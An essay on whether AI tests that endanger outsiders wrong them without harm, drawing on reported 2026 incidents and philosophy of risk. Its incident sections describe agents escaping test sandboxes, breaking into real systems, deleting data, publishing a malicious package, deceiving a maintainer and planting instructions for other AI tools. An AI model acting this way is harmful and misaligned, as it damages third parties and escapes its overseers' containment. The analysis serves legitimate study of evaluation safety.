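# Whether exposing outsiders to risk in AI tests wrongs them when no harm follows

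## AI tests that reached outsiders

An AI evaluation, or test, is a trial run of an AI system to find out what it can or will do. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their models before release, and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test them too. Most tests affect only the people running them. But in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed tests in which an AI system had reached the computers, accounts or inboxes of outsiders, meaning people and organisations that neither ran the test nor agreed to take part. A few of those outsiders had data copied or deleted. Many more were put at risk but not harmed.

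Moral philosophers have argued for decades over whether putting people at risk wrongs them if no harm follows. So have theorists of tort law, which determines when one person must compensate another for an injury. On an outcome-based account, whether an outsider was wronged depends on the harm that resulted, while on a risk-based account, exposing someone to risk can wrong them whatever happens next. The two accounts therefore lead to different verdicts on an AI test that ended without damage.

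### Why testers take the safeguards off

The best-documented cases come from tests of hacking skill. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the usual format, the capture-the-flag challenge. The tester gives the model a made-up scenario and hides secret information, the flag, on another machine in the network. The model has to break in and fetch it by whatever method it can find. It works as an agent, which means it runs commands on a computer, looks at the results and chooses its next step with no human in between. The Anthropic runs that went wrong lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours each.

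Developers release models to the public with several layers of protection. They train the model to refuse some requests, run separate programs called classifiers to detect and block dangerous activity, and monitor use. For a hacking test, they usually remove some of these protections, because if a classifier blocks the first suspicious command, the test ends and the tester learns very little about the model itself. OpenAI (2026) said it switched classifiers off to estimate the most its models could do. Anthropic made a similar point, adding that a developer needs to know what the underlying model can do in order to design the right safeguards for it.

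The tests removed safeguards to different degrees. Anthropic's models ran without classifiers or monitoring but kept their safety training. OpenAI's models ran without classifiers and were less inclined than usual to refuse hacking tasks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the institute disabled the classifiers and gave its agents open internet access, since a capable human attacker would have it. AISI said that such settings had been common practice in the field.

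Once the safeguards are off, outsiders depend on containment, the measures that keep the effects of a test away from them. Anthropic conceded that running a model this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A command that opens a pretend company's server will also open a real company's server, so an agent with orders to attack and a live connection can reach outsiders. In 2026, agents entered strangers' systems, logged in with passwords that strangers had left exposed, published software that other machines installed automatically, and wrote to people to try to talk them into something.

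### What happened in 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, announced in mid-July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know which model was behind the agent. On July 21 OpenAI said that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had escaped an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's live infrastructure. The models were searching for the solutions to the test they were taking, and found them in Hugging Face's database. Axios, in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), reported tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend, of which Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. A week later OpenAI added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. It saw no evidence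 of wider damage to those services, but had found a few more such accounts in other evaluations.

In response to the news, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs. On July 30 it reported that in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, a version of its model Claude had entered the real systems of other organisations (three in total). Anthropic had told the model in every prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments, had left internet access open.

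The consequences for the three organisations differed. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic later said that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

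In August, Anthropic reviewed a set of transcripts that its first search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried and failed to abort its task, then broke into third-party systems. The incident brought the total number of runs to seven. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

In September Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, the term for a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend. It had argued that the models believed they were in a simulation, and "arguably reasonably", given what it had told them. It withdrew this argument in its later assessment, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.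 It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, reading the evidence selectively in ways that favoured carrying on, and recklessness, a readiness to continue the task even when this could lead to harm.

The evidence for the new view came largely from reruns, in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript and edited what the model could see. When the edits made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model talked more about possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw single outputs from the incident, without what had led up to them, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much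 less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The reruns of the internal research model bear most directly on the question of harmless outcomes. In July, Anthropic presented the model's decision to stop its attack as the behaviour it most wanted to see. But the model continued the attack in most reruns from the same starting points, and Anthropic now thinks the stop may have been luck.

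Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In the revision, it attributes them to a fault in the models as well as the fault in the containment. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is now investigating all four incidents.

Between July 25 and July 28, AISI staff compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, in 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this deliberate access with the company's own incidents, in which a misconfiguration had put the models online.

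Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained harmful code. The maintainer spotted the code and refused it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm in the world, although it recorded some limited effects in contained circumstances. It also reported that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because individual people were alert, and that there was no technical barrier to prevent it if they had not been.

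The oldest of OpenAI's disclosed cases with a firm date began as desk research, not as a hacking exercise. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), citing the Australian prime minister's account, reports that OpenAI's research team had set an agent to look into public spending on medicine. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) dates the breach to the early hours of June 19, Australian time. The agent, running without the safeguards typical of public models, failed to get non-public data from one government health body and turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It broke in, retrieved public and non-public material, including parts of internal program files, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records, taken credentials or deleted anything. The prime minister,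 Anthony Albanese, still called the situation unacceptable, and part of the complaint was that the government had heard nothing until September.

In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said the access occurred "during internal training and evaluation", which would make this a test case. If that is right, testers cannot assume that only exercises in attacking computers put outsiders at risk.

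### A drunk driver and a revolver

Real incidents mix damage, intrusion and mere danger, which makes it hard to see what each contributes, so philosophers use simpler cases. Thomas Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* begins with Beth, who drinks too much and tries to drive home, swerving now and then. She narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian on the pavement, who never knows she was there.

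In the other standard case, a woman enters her sleeping housemate's room carrying a revolver with a bullet in one of its six chambers. She spins the cylinder, points the gun at her housemate and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and her housemate wakes in the morning unaware of what happened.

Almost everybody thinks that the woman with the revolver did something wrong, but it is hard to say what she did to her housemate, whose body, belongings and plans are exactly as they would have been after a quiet night. A reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell (2013), discussing an article by the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, noted the same tension in everyday moral talk. Many people, not only utilitarians, feel that judgements about risk are stand-ins for judgements about harmful acts. Yet it makes sense to say that a drunk driver who gets home safely did wrong, and to mean more than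 that she broke the criminal law.

An AI test is not much like the revolver case, because nobody at Anthropic or Irregular picked out the 15 systems that ran the package, just as Beth did not pick out Adam. Unlike driving home drunk, though, a test has a serious purpose. Everyone can also work out that the revolver's odds are one in six, whereas AISI had no such figure before it started. It has since found that about one run in twelve included an unsanctioned action, but that frequency is not the probability that somebody gets hurt.

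### Pure risk, and what it is to wrong someone

A person imposes a risk on someone else by acting in a way that makes that person more likely to suffer harm. Beth does this to Adam, and the woman with the revolver does it to her housemate. Both are pure risks, which Parr and Slavny (2019) define in *What's Wrong with Risk?* as risks that do not materialise into harm. They hold that imposing such risks is sometimes wrong. Rowe's stricter definition is more useful here, because it also requires that the person at risk does not know about the risk or have any beliefs about it.

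The second condition excludes fear. If the housemate hears about the revolver, she may be terrified, put a lock on her door or move out, and these would be real harms. Rowe treats them as distinct from the risk itself because they come from her learning of it. If a pure risk wrongs her, it must do so before she learns of it and even if she never does.

In 2026, anyone who might have installed the package from PyPI during its hour online, but did not and never heard of it, bore a pure risk. So did the users of the open-source project that AISI's agent tried to corrupt, as long as they remained unaware, because a maintainer's refusal kept the code from reaching them. Medicare patients are a doubtful case, because the portal holds non-sensitive information and it is not obvious that the intrusion endangered them at all. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted is not an example, because it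 was harmed. An organisation whose system an agent entered and left undamaged is not a clean example either, since somebody used its property without permission, which is a different complaint from having been in danger.

Wronging someone is narrower than acting badly. It means failing in a duty owed to that person, so that they in particular have a complaint. A tester who runs a sloppy evaluation on a machine with no network connection acts badly, since they waste money and may publish misleading results, but they don't wrong a stranger whose server the test could never reach. Rowe mentions two accounts of wronging. For the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, one person wrongs another by violating the other's right without justification or excuse. For the philosopher Rahul Kumar, it depends on whether the agent treated the other as someone with the standing to be owed a justification. Rowe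 does not choose between them, because Adam plausibly has a complaint against Beth on either account.

Wronging someone is also different from harming them. Rowe thinks that Beth wrongs Adam but that the risk does not harm him, so anyone who says that a harmless test wronged nobody needs to argue for it. The distinction matters in practice because many people believe that victims are owed compensation only if they suffered harm, and tort law generally requires harm too.

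An act is a *pro tanto* wrong (an older label is "prima facie wrong") if there is something against it that needs justifying, even if it turns out to be permissible once everything is weighed. Breaking a promise to meet a friend is a pro tanto wrong even if you break it to take a child to hospital. According to the Jotwell review, Oberdiek claims only that putting others at risk is wrong in this sense. The balance of reasons may often justify the risk, or the agent may have an excuse, and private law may not attach liability to it, as with many other moral wrongs. This claim is much easier to accept than the idea that every risky act wrongs somebody, which would condemn ordinary driving. If it is correct, a tester who put an outsider at risk must give a reason for doing so, even if no harm followed.

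### Judging by the facts or by the evidence

Rowe illustrates a further distinction with another case. Beth, intending to kill Adam, aims a six-shooter at him as he sits on a park bench. She pulls the trigger, reasonably believing that there is one bullet in the cylinder, but she has actually loaded a blank.

A *fact-relative* judgement goes by how things really were, and Adam was never in danger of being shot. An *evidence-relative* judgement goes by what Beth had reason to believe, which was that she was taking a one-in-six chance of killing him. On that judgement she acted wrongly whatever was in the gun, and Rowe calls what she did clearly wrongful. (His terms are "objective" and "subjective".) The two judgements can also differ in the opposite direction, when someone has every reason to think an act is safe and it is not.

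Anthropic believed its tests were safe, but agents with orders to attack were connected to the internet from the first command. Judged by the facts, then, the tests were unsafe. Judged by the evidence available at the time, the verdict depends on what Anthropic and Irregular had reason to believe, and a sincere belief that the environment was closed does not settle that. Anthropic itself said that carefully validating every internet path before the tests began, along with live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. AISI made a different mistake, since its staff knew the connection was open but did not expect agents to use it to target real people. AISI said that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

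The models' beliefs are a separate matter from either of these. Anthropic's revision concerns whether Claude was honest with itself about being in a simulation. An outsider's complaint is against the people who ran the test, so it should be judged by the evidence those people had.

That evidence has changed since July. In September Anthropic published results from a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which a misconfigured challenge could not be solved within its proper bounds. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, in every case after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far these figures apply to the real world. Even so, a tester who now gives such a model an attack task and an unchecked connection could hardly call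 a harmful action unforeseeable.

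## Establishing what outsiders were exposed to

Deciding whether a test wronged outsiders requires knowing what happened to each of them, and the public records are imprecise about this. *Incident 1633*, an entry on the AISI tests in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists software developers, open-source maintainers and users of the code-sharing site GitHub as the parties harmed. According to the entry's description, though, nobody identified any resulting real-world harm. In October, AISI (2026) repeated that the tests had caused no real-world harm but still called the incident serious.

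The word "harm" is too coarse to describe what outsiders were exposed to. An outsider may have suffered damage. An agent may have entered or used their property and left it unchanged. An agent may have tried to do something to them and failed. Or they may only have been in danger. The complaint is different in each case, and a single test can put different outsiders in different positions, so a judge has to consider each outsider separately.

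Damage is the easiest effect to recognise. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users (433 by the model's count), deleted one account and copied chat histories. OpenAI found that its agents had run their own code in 41 of Hugging Face's live server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face can't reverse the exposure of private data, though it can replace its passwords.

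Some intrusions look at first like mere entry but do damage. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 changed the settings of a stranger's machine to make it easier to get into, and Anthropic's internal research model left a remote-control script on a system it had entered. Nothing broke in either case, but the owner is less secure until somebody finds such a change and undoes it. An outsider's silence is also poor evidence that nothing happened, since the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

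### Harmless trespass

Suppose a stranger lets himself into your house while you are at work, naps in your bed and leaves. He damages nothing and you never find out. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein uses this case in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that the state may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. The nap leaves you no worse off, so the principle seems to give the state no grounds to forbid it. Yet most people think the stranger wronged you and the law should forbid what he did. Ripstein argues that he wronged you because you are sovereign over what is yours, so the decision about who used your bed was yours to make.

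A defender of the harm principle can reply that people would feel unsafe at home if the law allowed strangers to come in and nap, so a ban prevents harm. That may justify the ban, but it doesn't explain why you in particular, who lost nothing and felt nothing, have a complaint against this stranger.

Courts took the same view of trespass long ago. The casebook chapter *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* includes *Dougherty v. Stepp*, a North Carolina case from 1835. The defendant went onto the plaintiff's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge told the jury that this was not a trespass. The appeal court held that every unauthorised entry onto someone's land is a trespass, and that the injury to the land affects the amount of damages.

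The 2026 case closest to the nap involves a storage service OpenAI has not named. OpenAI's agents had the login details of one of the service's users, which were already public, and kept credentials and attack tools in that user's account from July 9 to July 13. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the service or its data beyond this use of the account. The attack tools make this case different from the nap. The Medicare breach is mostly of this kind too, although the agent there took internal files.

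The 15 systems that ran the malicious package from PyPI are harder to classify. Anthropic now believes that all of them belonged to security firms that deliberately install new packages in sealed environments to check them for malicious code. Fourteen picked up the package as part of that work, and it is doubtful that anyone trespassed on them. The model did trespass on the fifteenth, which belonged to the firm whose credentials it used to get further in.

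Unlike Ripstein's stranger, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic chose to go in. A tester is more like someone whose dog gets through the fence and falls asleep on the neighbour's bed. The neighbour has a complaint against the owner regardless of what the dog might have bitten, but how serious it is depends a good deal on how well the owner had kept up the fence.

### Failed attempts and risk alone

AISI's most serious case was an agent's attempt to get malicious code past a maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. AISI also found that the agent had tried to plant instructions where other people's AI coding tools might read and follow them.

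An attempt has a target, and the agent had researched the project's maintainers, so they were not just members of a large population who all faced the same risk. An attempt also requires intent. Nobody at AISI intended to attack anyone, and it is unclear whether the agent did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model in simulated replications of the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

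AISI itself, then, exposed the maintainer to a risk, and the agent's attempt is strong evidence that the risk was large. The agent also lied to the maintainer and wasted their time, which gives them a grievance separate from the risk. The law may not offer them much. In August 2026 the law firm Lowenstein pointed out that the AISI tests had affected private individuals with no contractual link to the tester. It suggested that the most immediate legal claim might be for breach of GitHub's terms, but that claim would belong to GitHub rather than the maintainer.

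Everyone else an agent could have reached was exposed only to risk. In all 122 of AISI's runs, an agent with orders to attack had open internet access. AISI found nothing out of scope in 112 of them, but even in those runs the agent could have reached outsiders' systems. The targets that Anthropic's research model scanned and left alone are a borderline case, because the model made contact with their systems but went no further. The clearest case of risk alone is an organisation that the model could have scanned but didn't. Its logs contain no trace of the test, and nobody will ever notify it.

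Hardly any of the disclosed incidents put outsiders at risk without an agent touching their systems. In most of them, an agent at least entered an outside system. The AI Incident Database lists another from August, in which a Meta model reportedly exploited a flaw in a real outside service during a hacking test. But testers and victims usually discover these incidents through what an agent touched, so tests that put people at risk without touching anything of theirs are probably much more common than the public record suggests.

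### What the testers knew

AISI knew its containment had a gap, because it had opened the connection so that agents could download tools. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. It could have restricted the connection more tightly, since by its own account it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

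The models in Anthropic's tests could reach the internet, though Anthropic believed they couldn't. The first known incident was in January, and Anthropic did not discover the open connection until July. The models needed no special skill to get out, and a tester can fairly easily check whether a machine can reach the internet. Unlike AISI, Anthropic never accepted the risk, because it thought there was none and so never weighed it.

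OpenAI had a real fence, and its agents broke through it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. On the face of it, this is the most excusable of the three, as nobody can patch a flaw that nobody knows about. OpenAI's own chronology weakens the excuse:

- By May 26, agents had got onto the internet through the same software, and around that time an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access.
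- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about an evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided that it did not need to be stopped.
- On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew of.
- On July 7 OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By July 9 the agents were out again, through a different flaw.

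OpenAI could not have known about that last flaw, but it could have known that its agents were searching this software for flaws and finding them. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see at the time how significant the agents' actions were. This raises the question of whose knowledge counts when the tester is a company. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, a company can reduce its fault by keeping its leaders less informed. It seems fairer to judge the company by what its staff collectively knew.

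There are therefore three grades of fault: knowingly accepting an exposure, failing to check for one, and failing to stop an attack that nobody foresaw. A tester can move from one grade to another while the tests are still running. By the time OpenAI restarted testing on July 7, its fault was more serious than failing to stop an unforeseen attack.

### Whose probability counts

The size of a risk depends on who estimates it and when. Estimates made in hindsight are the least reliable. Once a test is over, the harm has either happened or not, so its estimated probability would be one or zero, and every harmless test would count as riskless. Hindsight can also lead people to judge the testers too harshly, because warnings like OpenAI's look much clearer to someone who knows what happened next.

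Another candidate is objective chance, which writers on the ethics of risk usually understand as the frequency with which relevantly similar cases end in harm, regardless of what anyone believes. That works for the revolver but not for a new model in a new environment, where nobody knows the frequency. The tester's sincere opinion is easier to find out, but Anthropic's case shows that this standard is too lenient.

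Rowe describes an evidence-relative view of Oberdiek's that avoids both problems. The risk is what a reasonable person would estimate from the evidence, and that person uses objective probabilities where they are available. To handle a case like Anthropic's, the reasonable person must also make the obvious checks, or ignorance would be a way of keeping the risk low. A tester in this position can break the estimate into three parts:

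*probability of harm = (chance that an agent can get out) × (chance that it acts against outsiders if it can) × (chance that someone suffers harm if it does)*

At AISI, the chance that an agent could get out was 1, because the connection was open. Anthropic put the chance in its own tests at 0 without checking. At OpenAI, a reasonable estimate would have started low and risen with each warning.

The chance of harm once an agent acts against outsiders is the hardest part to estimate. AISI found no harm from any of its 10 runs with unsanctioned actions, but even if the runs had been independent, that result would be statistically compatible with a true harm rate of about one in four. AISI also thought several of the runs had come close to causing harm.

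### Why past frequencies do not carry over

Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8.2%, but the rate differed so much by model that this figure is a poor estimate of the chance that a given agent with an open connection will act against outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5, or 20.9%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was one of 35, or 2.9%. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs combined.

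This is the reference-class problem. Any particular case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome differs between them. The next run of Mythos 5 belongs to the class of Mythos 5 runs and to the class of runs of AI agents on simulated networks. The data do not determine which class to use. The result of none in 44 also gives little reassurance about the other models, because Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from several developers, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

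Anthropic originally counted six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate is roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's testing was safer, because the two organisations counted different things. AISI counted runs in which an agent did anything unsanctioned on the live internet, whether or not it worked, while Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. All of AISI's runs had an internet connection, whereas Anthropic searched runs in which Claude could have obtained one. Anthropic's rate also depends on how widely it searched. When it extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, the count rose to seven runs and the rate fell to about 1 in 69 million, although nobody had become any safer.

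Neither figure measures harm or the risk of the next test. Both figures come from models and environments that testers are already replacing. AISI, for example, no longer gives agents open internet access by default. The runs also weren't independent of one another. Four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same company, and some of AISI's agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

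If the agent has orders to attack and the connection is open or unchecked, AISI's 8.2% is the more relevant of the two figures to start from, and the tester should have specific reasons for using a lower one.

### A worked example

Because the real figures are so uncertain, this example uses an invented test of 1,000 independent runs in which every probability is known. Each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $200,000 loss to one outside organisation, and a million organisations are equally likely to be the one affected. The chance that all 1,000 runs pass without a loss is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one loss is about 9.5%. The example leaves out the cost of precautions.

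| | One test | 100 such tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hits | 0.1 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one hit | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| Expected loss | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Risk to each organisation | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

A single test exposes any one organisation to a 1 in 10 million risk of losing $200,000, an expected cost of two cents. Few people would make even a small effort to avoid that risk. But a tester who runs 100 such tests can be practically certain that some organisation will lose $200,000, without being able to say which one.

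In the 2026 tests, unlike in the example, outsiders were not equally exposed and the runs were not independent. A company with the same name as the fictional target, or a security firm that installs every new package, faced much more than an equal share of the risk. The runs were linked because one misconfiguration can open the connection for every run in an environment.

To see what the second point changes, suppose there is a one in ten chance that the environment is open. Each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hit if it is open and no chance if it is closed. The average chance per run is still 1 in 10,000, and the expected loss is still $20,000. The chance of at least one hit falls to 6.3%, because hits can now occur only if the environment is open. But if the tester checks the connection and finds it open, the chance for that test is 63%. A tester who doesn't check doesn't know whether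 the test has a 63% chance of at least one hit or no chance.

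## Judging a test by its outcome

Suppose a tester skips the check on the test's connection, which turns out to have been open, but by luck none of the thousand runs affects an outsider. Every outsider is as well off as if the test had never taken place, so several well-known moral theories imply that the tester wronged none of them. The theories differ in their reasons for this conclusion and in whether they imply that the tester did anything wrong at all.

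### Adding up the consequences

Consequentialists believe that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. On *actual-outcome* consequentialism, an act is right if nothing else the agent could have done would have turned out better, and otherwise it is wrong. What the agent believed, or should have believed, makes no difference. The argument about the lucky test is short:

1. Only what actually resulted from the test, compared with what would have resulted from the alternatives, can make it wrong.
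2. No outsider ended up worse off because of the test.
3. So nothing about outsiders makes the test wrong.

Even a test that harmed no one was wrong by this standard if the tester could have run a more informative one for the same money. The second step is also harder to establish than it looks, because a test can have consequences after it ends. An outsider who hears about a test may spend a week searching its own logs, and that lost time counts against the test. Other side effects count in the tester's favour. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, so on this view Anthropic's discovery counts in favour of the breach, though Hugging Face might disagree.

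*Expected-outcome* consequentialists judge an act by the evidence available at the time. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and call the act wrong if some alternative had a higher total. In the earlier example, there is a one in ten chance that the environment is open, and the expected loss to outsiders is $20,000. Suppose that checking the connection and closing it would cost $5,000 and remove the danger. Skipping the check saves $5,000 at an expected cost of $20,000, so on this view it is wrong whatever happens next. An actual-outcome consequentialist can't judge the act until the outcome is known. There is a 93.7% chance that no run hits anybody, and in that case skipping the check was right, because the tester saved $5,000 and nobody lost anything.

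So an expected-outcome consequentialist can condemn a harmless test, but that doesn't give any outsider a complaint of their own. Suppose the only servers at risk belong to the tester, and the expected loss is still $20,000. Skipping the check is still wrong by the same margin of $15,000, even though no outsider is involved. In both versions, the act is wrong because the total expected outcome is worse than it could have been, and the tester doesn't owe a better total to anyone in particular.

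A consequentialist could add that the law should let endangered people complain, because testers would then take more care. That may be a good reason to have such a law, but on this view the outsider's complaint matters only because it makes testers careful. If another method made them just as careful for less money, the outsider would have no grounds for complaint.

### Rights that depend on the facts

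People who reject consequentialism, and think that to wrong someone is to violate their rights, can also conclude that a harmless test wronged nobody if they hold that these rights are fact-relative. On that view, whether the tester breached the rights depends on the facts, not on the tester's evidence.

Steel (2025) gives a good argument for rights of this kind in *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*. Suppose Ann reasonably but mistakenly believes that Bob is attacking her, and she is about to injure him to save herself. Given her evidence, she may do so. Yet most people think Bob may fight back, which suggests that he still has a right not to be injured, despite her reasonable belief. Steel adds that if Bob could stop her only by throwing her chest containing £10,000 at her, he could do so. It is then hard to see why he couldn't take the £10,000 afterwards if she had injured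 him and he needed the money to undo the harm.

Steel is writing about people who do cause harm, but a defender of harmless tests can apply the same reasoning to testers who don't. If Ann's good evidence doesn't clear her when she causes harm, a tester's bad evidence shouldn't condemn them when they cause none. On this view, outsiders have a right not to be harmed, whether someone has breached it depends on the facts, and nobody breaches it in a harmless test, however careless the tester was.

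A tester who adopts this defence must also accept that Anthropic's sincere belief that its environment was closed is irrelevant to whether it wronged the company whose records Claude deleted. The defence doesn't cover harmless trespass either, because an owner's right to decide who uses their property is, if anything, a clearer case of a fact-relative right. The user whose storage account OpenAI's agents used for four days can therefore still complain. The defence works only against outsiders who were merely in danger or were the targets of failed attempts, and even then it assumes that the right not to be harmed is the only right at stake. If outsiders also have a right that others take reasonable precautions, a tester who took none has in fact breached it, even if no harm followed.

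The self-defence argument also creates a problem for the view it is meant to support. Suppose the sleeping housemate wakes up, sees the revolver and knocks it away, breaking the other woman's finger. The chamber under the hammer was empty. On a strictly fact-relative view, the housemate was in no danger, so she injured somebody because of a reasonable mistake, and the woman with the revolver is the one with a complaint. Almost nobody would accept that. A defender of the view can say that the woman with the revolver lost her protection by behaving so culpably, but then the risk she imposed changed what the two of them owe each other before it caused any harm.

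### Culpable, but wronging nobody

The American legal philosopher Heidi Hurd has a different way of explaining what is bad about careless risk-taking. In "The Deontology of Negligence" (1996) she argued that it shows something about the person who takes the risk and does no wrong to the person endangered. Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, restated the position in a critique of George Fletcher, who had proposed that people should pay for harm when they impose more risk on others than others impose on them. She objected that on Fletcher's reasoning they should pay for the risk whether or not any harm followed. Her own argument runs roughly as follows:

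1. If the physical world is deterministic, at least above the atomic scale, every event has a probability of one or zero. A bullet that misses someone's head by an inch was never going to hit.
2. A risk is therefore not a thing in the world that can strike people. It is a summary of what somebody has reason to expect, given what they know.
3. A person who never learns of a risk, and whom it never harms, has lost nothing. Someone who walks under a badly secured safe that doesn't fall is no worse off than someone who took another street.
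4. To wrong a person is to inflict an unjustified harm on them. "No harm, no foul," as Hurd puts it.
5. So a person who takes careless risks with others, and harms none of them, wrongs none of them.

Hurd thinks such a person can still be blameworthy. She separates *wrongdoing*, a fault in the act, from *culpability*, a fault in the actor, and admits that people don't ordinarily use the word "wrong" this way. The criminal law may punish culpability alone, as it does with reckless driving. Tort law exists to repair wrongs, and here there is nothing to repair. (Courts also require harm before anyone can sue for negligence. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) argues for abolishing that requirement.) If Hurd is right, the public may criticise AISI for giving attack agents open internet access, and a regulator might penalise it. But a software user whom the agents could have harmed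 but didn't has no more of a grievance than anyone else who reads about it.

Her second argument is that the definition is circular. A risk is always a risk of some wrong, so anyone who says that the wrong consists in risking has defined it in terms of itself. Placani (2016), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, answers this by separating the act from its result. In her example, a woman takes aim at her mother from a distance, and a passing car blocks the shot. What the daughter has already done is one wrong and the killing would have been another, so the definition isn't circular. A simpler answer is to define risk as a probability of *harm*. We can describe a company's loss of its records without mentioning wrongs, and then say that exposing a company to that loss without good reason wrongs it. Placani's own positive argument doesn't extend to AI tests, since it covers only people who intend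 to do harm.

The appeal to determinism is not enough on its own. On Hurd's view, a careless tester is culpable because of what it had reason to expect, so she already lets evidence decide whether the tester is at fault. She needs a further reason why evidence can't also decide what the tester owed to others. She argues that any standard of risk requires a vantage point, and that it is arbitrary to judge people from one that isn't theirs, the victim's or God's. This is a fair objection to Fletcher's theory, which requires comparing all the risks that two strangers impose on each other. It is much weaker when the question is whether a test machine could reach the internet, because a tester that hadn't checked could have reached the better-informed vantage point in a few minutes.

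That leaves the third and fourth steps. Many philosophers who reject Hurd's conclusion accept the third and deny that risk by itself is a harm. The fourth is the weak one because it is hard to reconcile with the case of the stranger who naps in your bed. If Hurd calls the nap a harm, then a harm can leave its victim no worse off, and it is difficult to explain why being in danger couldn't be one too. If she says instead that the stranger is merely culpable, she has to explain why you, and not just the police, are entitled to an apology.

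Hurd has another argument, made with Moore in *Negligence in the Air* (2002), that doesn't depend on the maxim. They distinguish being negligent from being negligent *towards* a particular person. Many lawyers have favoured the second notion, quoting an old maxim that negligence "in the air" is not enough for liability. Hurd and Moore reply that whether an act is negligent depends on all its risks together, so it makes no sense to single out one as the risk that made it negligent.

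Their point fits the invented test of 1,000 runs well, since the risk to any single organisation was too small to make the tester careless, and only the total risk was large enough. But in the 2026 tests, the danger to a company that shared its name with the fictional target, or to a maintainer whom an agent had researched, was enough to make the test careless even if nobody else had been exposed, so it is natural to say that the tester was careless towards that company or maintainer.

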